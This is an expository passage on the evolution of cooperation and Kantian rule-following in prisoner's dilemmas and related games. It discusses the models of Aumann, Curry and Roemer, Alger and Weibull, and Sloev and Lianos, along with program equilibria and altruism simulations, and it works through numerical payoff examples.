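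Aumann's version of rule rationality avoids these disputes because it doesn't imply that the act is rational in every case. Suppose nine out of ten people who offer Bill a swap will deal with him again, and cooperating with them earns him 1 more in the long run than defecting. With the tenth, he loses 1 by cooperating. A habit of always cooperating earns him an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 more per swap than always defecting. If he could tell the two kinds of people apart effortlessly, he would earn 0.9 more. So the habit is his best policy if telling them apart would take effort equivalent to losing more than 0.1 per swap.

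Binmore explains cooperation in the laboratory in much the same way. He thinks the experiment reminds people of a norm that works well in their daily lives, where they meet the same people again and can punish cheats. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a common-fund game to the research assistants helping her study the Orma of East Africa, they at once called it the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as a school, although her game lacked the custom's strict enforcement. Binmore adds that in Western experiments, just over half of the participants cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing when they play common-fund games repeatedly against new opponents.

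Someone with one of Aumann's habits would stop cooperating once he had learned what kind of game he was in, whereas a strict follower of a universalisable rule would continue. But participants who stop may instead be conditional cooperators who have met too many defectors, so the decline in cooperation doesn't prove that they were following a habit.

Heller and Winter add that a rule of thumb can benefit a person because his opponent sees it. In their model, players can treat several different games as the same, and the opponent may observe that they do. Suppose again that Rose decides first whether to hand over her cap. If she does, Bill gets 3 for handing over his own, whether or not anyone is watching. Half the time nobody is watching, and he gets 4 if he keeps his cap. The other half, their neighbours are watching, and he would lose so much goodwill by keeping it that he ends up with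 1.

If Bill distinguishes the two situations, he keeps his cap when nobody is watching. Rose foresees this and keeps hers, so they get 2 each on those occasions and 3 each on the others. If he treats the situations as the same, keeping his cap is worth 2.5 on average and handing it over is worth 3, so he always hands it over. Rose can see that he makes no distinction, so she always hands over hers first. He then gets 3 every time, which is half a point more on average than he would get by distinguishing the situations.

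The benefit disappears if Rose can't see how Bill decides, since he could then distinguish the two situations and keep both caps when nobody was watching. It also disappears if they choose at the same time and Rose maximises her payoff in each game, because she then keeps her cap whatever she knows about his habits. Heller and Winter's players choose rules for their own gain, and they don't have to be able to accept everyone following the same rule. In a single unobserved swap with a stranger, neither their model nor Aumann's gives Bill a reason to hand over his cap once he has recognised what kind of situation he is in.

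## Checking what happens when rule followers meet defectors

Even if Bill keeps the rule, whether people like him stay common depends on how well they do compared with people who don't follow it. Suppose a share r of a large population always cooperates in Game A, as Roemer's rule requires, while everyone else maximises their own payoff, and people meet in pairs at random. By the same arithmetic we used for Bill's guess about Rose's choice, a rule follower gets 1 + 2r on average and a maximiser gets 2 + 2r.

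| Share of followers | Follower's average | Maximiser's average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The maximiser earns 1 more than the rule follower, whatever the share of followers. Evolutionary game theorists assume that a type spreads when it earns more than the others, because its members have more children or because other people copy them. If each person leaves successors in proportion to his payoff, the share of followers falls from 90 per cent to 46 per cent after seven generations and 6 per cent after twelve. The average payoff falls from 2.9 to about 2.1 over those twelve generations. In Game B the maximiser's lead is 1 + r, so it is largest when nearly everyone else keeps the rule.

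When more than half of the population follows the rule, each follower earns more than the payoff of 2 they would get if nobody did. Followers still lose out because they compete with the maximisers in their own population, who earn even more.

### Telling followers from maximisers

Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, model rule followers as Kantians who care only about their own payoffs. These Kantians universalise with each other, but they protect themselves by playing as payoff maximisers when they know they face one. In Game A they earn what Gauthier's constrained maximisers earn when everyone can see who is who, which is 2 + r on average, compared with 2 for a maximiser, so the Kantians take over. Curry and Roemer prove that this happens in every prisoner's dilemma, provided that players can recognise each other's type.

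They also consider players who know only how common each type is. A Kantian then asks what he would get if all the Kantians, himself included, acted alike and the maximisers defected. In Game A he gets 1 + 2r if the Kantians cooperate and 2 if they don't, so he cooperates only while Kantians make up at least half of the population. As long as they cooperate, they earn 1 less than the maximisers and their share falls. Once it drops below one half, they defect too.

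Curry and Roemer conclude that unrecognised Kantians either die out or behave exactly like maximisers. In Game A, nearly half the population might remain Kantian without anyone ever handing over a cap.

They find the same pattern when a coin toss decides which of two people will divide a sum of money. Two Kantians each plan to share it equally, and because they dislike risk, they are better off with a guaranteed half than with an even chance of everything or nothing. A maximiser who wins the toss keeps it all. The Kantians do better than maximisers if they can recognise each other and worse if they can't.

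Maximisers again have a reason to pass for cooperators. The economist Arthur Robson suggested in 1990 that cooperators might use a signal, a "secret handshake", to find each other. Curry and Roemer think this would work only for a while in a prisoner's dilemma, because eventually somebody will learn the handshake, defect, and get a payoff of 4 from every Kantian they meet.

They think signals are more useful where people can punish each other afterwards. Kantians defect against maximisers, so a defection alone doesn't show that someone has broken the rule. But a man who exchanges the handshake with Rose and then keeps his cap can't claim he took her for a maximiser.

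### Meeting one's own kind

Followers can also survive without recognising anyone if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this as the probability that a follower meets a follower minus the probability that a maximiser meets a follower. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself.

With this index, a follower meets another follower with probability r + σ(1 − r), and a maximiser meets a follower with probability r(1 − σ). In Game A, the follower's average payoff minus the maximiser's is 2σ − 1, so followers spread if σ is above one half, however rare they are. The next table shows the meetings at which the two types earn the same.

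| Share of followers | Follower meets a follower | Maximiser meets a follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 45% |

The symmetry argument had the same threshold of 50 percentage points, but it required Bill to treat his own choice as evidence about Rose's. Here the followers keep meeting each other, and nobody has to draw that inference.

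Followers who play Game A only with their siblings break even. Alger and Weibull consider children who take their type from either parent with equal chances, where the parents paired up regardless of type. Two siblings take their type from the same parent half the time, and otherwise their types are unrelated, so σ is exactly one half. For half-siblings σ is one quarter, and followers die out. The biologist William Hamilton reached the same arithmetic for genes in the 1960s. Natural selection favors helping a relative if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of the two, exceeds the loss to the helper. Cooperating in Game A loses Bill 1 and gives Rose 2, so selection favors it only if their relatedness is more than one half.

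In Game B, followers can establish themselves once σ is above one third, but they take over completely only if it is above one half. At σ = 0.4, the population settles into a mixture in which a third of its members follow the rule.

Alger and Weibull let almost any preferences compete, not just two fixed types. They found that a population of homo moralis, a player who puts some weight on the payoff he would get if the other player did as he does, is evolutionarily stable when that weight equals σ. Suppose everyone plays y and a few newcomers play x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so he earns (1 − σ)V(x, y) + σV(x, x) on average. This is also the utility of homo moralis with weight σ. Residents with that weight have therefore picked the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most, and a newcomer who plays anything else earns less.

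The proof assumes that preferences are private, so each player knows how common the types are among the people he meets but not the type of the person in front of him. It also assumes that nobody chooses his partner and that homo moralis has a single best reply to the strategy the residents play. With random matching, σ is 0 and the stable type is the ordinary payoff maximiser.

In Game A, the theorem supports weaker conclusions about morality than it might seem to. Homo moralis keeps his cap unless his weight is at least one half, so at σ = 0.3 a population with a weight of 0.3 behaves identically to a population of pure maximisers, and the theorem doesn't favour either. Alger and Weibull also show that selection acting directly on strategies, with no preferences at all, leads to the same behaviour when best replies are unique, so what evolves might be a habit. And if the weight of 0.10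 that van Leeuwen and Alger estimated in the laboratory reflects how people meet, the index is far too low for anyone to swap caps.

In 2016 Alger and Weibull extended the analysis to larger groups. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* describes Homo moralis in this setting as imagining that each of the others switches to his strategy with probability k, independently of the rest. Cooperation can then be easier in a larger group. Suppose every pound that a member puts into a common fund returns 40 pence to each member, so that he loses 60 pence by contributing a pound. In a group of four he imagines an average of 3k others joining him, so he contributes only if k is at least one half. In a group of ten, k need only be one sixth.

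*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* infers from the 2016 result that enough assortativity in symmetric social dilemmas selects the same cooperation as Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. This inference holds for Games A and B but not for Game C, where Berge and Kantian players behave differently.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can recognize each other exactly, which is hard for people to do. Suppose Bill and Rose each write a program to play Game A for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Both submit one that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. They get 3 each. If Bill submitted any other program, Rose's would defect and he would get at most 2. Neither gains by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Moshe Tennenholtz called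 this a program equilibrium in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Defecting no longer dominates, because what Rose's program does now depends on what Bill submits.

The copy test is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a stray comment in Bill's code is enough to make the two programs defect against each other. Bill's program could instead run Rose's to see what it does, but if hers also runs his, neither ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles such cases by counting a program that never halts as, for example, a defector.

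*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses programs that prove things about the other program's code instead of running it. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a simple version that defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

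Two such programs cooperate with each other, although each seems to have to wait for the other. If there is a short enough proof of the statement "both programs cooperate", both programs will find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. So a proof exists, both programs find it, and Bill and Rose get 3 each. Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, so the 2016 paper needed a bounded version for programs with limited time.

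Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Rose submits a program that always defects, no program can get Bill more than 2. The players can cooperate by using their ability to read each other's code, but both have to use it.

Like Danielson's two programs, the copier and the proof-seeker differ in how they treat an unconditional follower of Roemer's rule. The copier defects and gets 4, while the proof-seeker cooperates and gets 3. In a population of proof-seekers, unconditional followers and maximisers who can all read each other, the proof-seekers earn more than the maximisers only if they outnumber the unconditional followers. This is because a maximiser gets one point more than a proof-seeker from each unconditional follower.

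### Whether a conditional rule is still a rule for everyone

In words, the copier's rule is "Cooperate with anyone who follows this rule, and defect against everyone else". Bill can accept everyone following it, since each person would then get 3. It also fixes a weakness in the maxim "Cooperate only with cooperators", which two people can both obey while keeping their caps. Two people who recognise each other as followers of the copier's rule must hand over their caps. Bill doesn't have to care about Rose to follow the rule, because his choice depends on which rule she follows and not on how much she gets.

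But the test imagines that everyone follows the rule, so it doesn't check the half of the rule about outsiders. Suppose half the population follows one version of the rule and the other half follows a version that differs only in its wording. Each version passes the test, since everyone would get 3 if all followed it. In this mixed population, though, members of each half defect against the other, and everyone gets 2.5 on average.

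Bill may also meet a trusting outsider, who is certain to cooperate. If he defects against her to get both caps, his plan depends on there being people who don't follow his rule, and it fails Kant's test on Korsgaard's reading for the same reason the opportunist's maxim did. If he only wants to avoid ending up with 1, he has no need to defect against her. The proof-seeker's rule is therefore the easier of the two to defend as a rule for everyone.

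Neither rule is much help to two strangers with caps, because its followers, like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, must be able to recognise each other. A program also can't change its code after reading the other's, whereas Bill can recognise Rose as a fellow follower, feel sure she will cooperate, and still keep his cap.

*Universalizing and The We* makes the rule conditional in another way, by letting the player decide whether to universalise. If he does, he receives a "psychic" payoff equal to what he would have got if the other player had acted as he did. A player who universalises and cooperates feels as if he has R, even when he has been cheated, which the paper likens to forgiveness. One who universalises and defects feels as if he has only P, even when he has actually got more, which the paper likens to guilt. A player who doesn't universalise gets his ordinary payoff.

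Universalising is worthwhile only if the player then cooperates, because R is greater than P. In the only equilibrium where both players behave alike, each universalises and cooperates with probability (R − P)/(T − P), and otherwise defects without universalising. At this probability, each player is indifferent between the two. The probability is one half in Games A and B and two sevenths in Game C, so players cooperate less when the temptation is larger.

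In Game A, this player hands over his cap half the time, so among maximisers he loses half as much as a strict follower. He earns 0.5 less than a maximiser, whatever the share of each in the population, so he still dies out under random matching, but more slowly than a strict follower.

Even if Bill knows that Rose will defect, the model gives him a psychic payoff of 3 for universalising and cooperating and 2 for defecting, which implies that he should hand his cap to a known cheat every time. The paper excludes the equilibria in which one player does this and the other exploits him, on the ground that an autonomous player assumes the other is autonomous too, but that assumption is false in a population that includes defectors.

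### Kantians and maximisers in other games

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions, but when players choose amounts, a Kantian can avoid being exploited by applying the proportional test only to what he gives above a maximiser's contribution, as Sloev and Lianos propose. Suppose each unit contributed to a shared project is worth 1 to both players, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. A maximiser contributes 1 unit whatever the other does, and the best common contribution is 2. A Kantian who applies the test to his whole contribution gives about 1.62 when he meets a maximiser. If he applies it only to the part above 1, he gives 1, the same as the maximiser.

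| Pair | Test on the whole contribution | Test on the part above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 2 each | 2 each |
| Kantian and maximiser | Kantian 1.31, maximiser 2.12 | 1.5 each |
| Two maximisers | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma between types, and Kantians die out. In the right-hand column, Kantians earn more than maximisers whenever there are other Kantians to meet, and Sloev and Lianos prove that they are evolutionarily stable. They stress that their Kantian never abandons his method, whereas Curry and Roemer's becomes a maximiser when he meets one. But Sloev and Lianos's Kantian still gives 2 to one partner and 1 to another, so he has to know whom he is facing, and their population analysis assumes that types are visible. It also assumes that two Kantians settle on 2 units each, although 1 each also passes the test.

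If Bill and Rose choose probabilities of cooperating, the reference point needs no change, because a defector's probability is 0 and multiplying it leaves it at 0. When Bill applies the proportional test to a known defector, only his own probability changes, so he keeps his cap. The defector can exploit Bill only if Bill follows the simple rule of doing what he would like both players to do, or can't tell whom he has met.

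A Kantian can fare badly when firms compete on quantity. Suppose the price, after costs, is 12 minus the total output of two firms. Two maximisers produce 4 each and earn 16 each, while two Kantians can produce 3 each and earn 18 each. In a mixed pair, the Kantian wants to scale both outputs by the same factor until they total 6. The maximiser produces 6 minus half of the Kantian's output, so the total exceeds 6 unless the Kantian produces nothing. The Kantian therefore produces nothing, and the maximiser earns 36.

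In *Moral Geometry*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) let the Kantian choose and announce the scale for his test beforehand. When firms compete on quantity, he can get as close as he likes to the 16 he would earn as a maximiser, but no further. When they compete on price, he can do slightly better than a maximiser would. In their example, a Kantian earns 42.9 if he applies the test to prices as they stand and about 44.6 if he uses the right scale, while two maximisers earn 44.4 each. Sloev and Lianos check that he would not prefer any small common change to these outcomes, but they do not check large ones. Choosing the scale that earns him the most also moves the Kantian some way from asking what everyone should do.

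In *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, Kordonis (2016) has each player imagine a group of people who will all use his strategy, and treat the strategies of everyone outside it as fixed. In his fishing example, a fisher who puts in effort u gets a payoff of u × (1 − average effort) − u², where the first term is his catch and the second is his toil. Each fisher gets 0.111 if everyone maximises his own payoff, and 0.125 if everyone imagines the whole lake as his group. If half of them maximise and the other half, the rule followers, take each other as their group, the followers fish less and get 0.114, while the maximisers get 0.119.

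These followers do better than they would if nobody followed the rule, unlike followers in an evenly split population in Game A. The maximisers do better still, so selection works against the followers here too. But the followers are safer than Bill because they hold back less when there are fewer of them, and a lone follower fishes exactly like a maximiser.

Roemer claimed in his 2019 book that Kantians drive payoff maximisers to extinction in games of pure coordination. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, modelled the dynamics explicitly and showed that they don't always. In the game that pays 9 each for matching on "high" and 7 each for matching on "low", Kantians choose "high". Let r be the Kantians' share of the population. If the maximisers have settled on "low" and nobody can tell who is who, a Kantian earns 9r on average and a maximiser 7(1 − r), so Kantians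 lose ground if r is below 7/16. If r starts above 7/16, "high" is better for the maximisers too. Once the maximisers switch, everyone gets 9 and neither type displaces the other.

### Altruists under the same pressure

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) tests altruism in a similar way. Each of 10,000 simulated players puts a fixed weight between 0 and 1 on the other player's payoff and the remaining weight on their own. Players know each other's weights and play an equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, but they reproduce according to their actual payoffs. Altruism can spread in a population that starts out purely selfish.

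Cooperation evolves in only some prisoner's dilemmas. The general condition is that R + P exceeds T + S, which means that a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. With T, P and S as in Game B, R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, would have to be above 4, but in Game B it is 3. When this condition holds, a mildly altruistic person may cooperate with cooperators and defect against the selfish. If R were 4.5 in Game B, people who give the other player's payoff a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 would do this.

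Even then the population doesn't settle down. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to coordinate with each other, so unconditional cooperators overtake them. Selfish players then exploit the unconditional cooperators and spread rapidly until conditional cooperators, who refuse to be exploited, recover.

Games A, B and C don't meet the condition, because in each one an altruist who would cooperate with a cooperator would also cooperate with a defector. Curry and Roemer's Kantians did well in Game A when others could recognise them, because they choose differently depending on whom they face, while an altruist gives the other player's payoff the same weight whoever that player is.

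Salahshour and Couzin call the assumption that players recognise each other's preferences crucial. According to *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), the assumption that people know exactly how altruistic someone else is can rarely be defended outside the laboratory. In Game A, this knowledge wouldn't help the altruist. If Rose is selfish, finding out that Bill is an altruist wouldn't change what she does, and she would only learn that she will end up with both caps.
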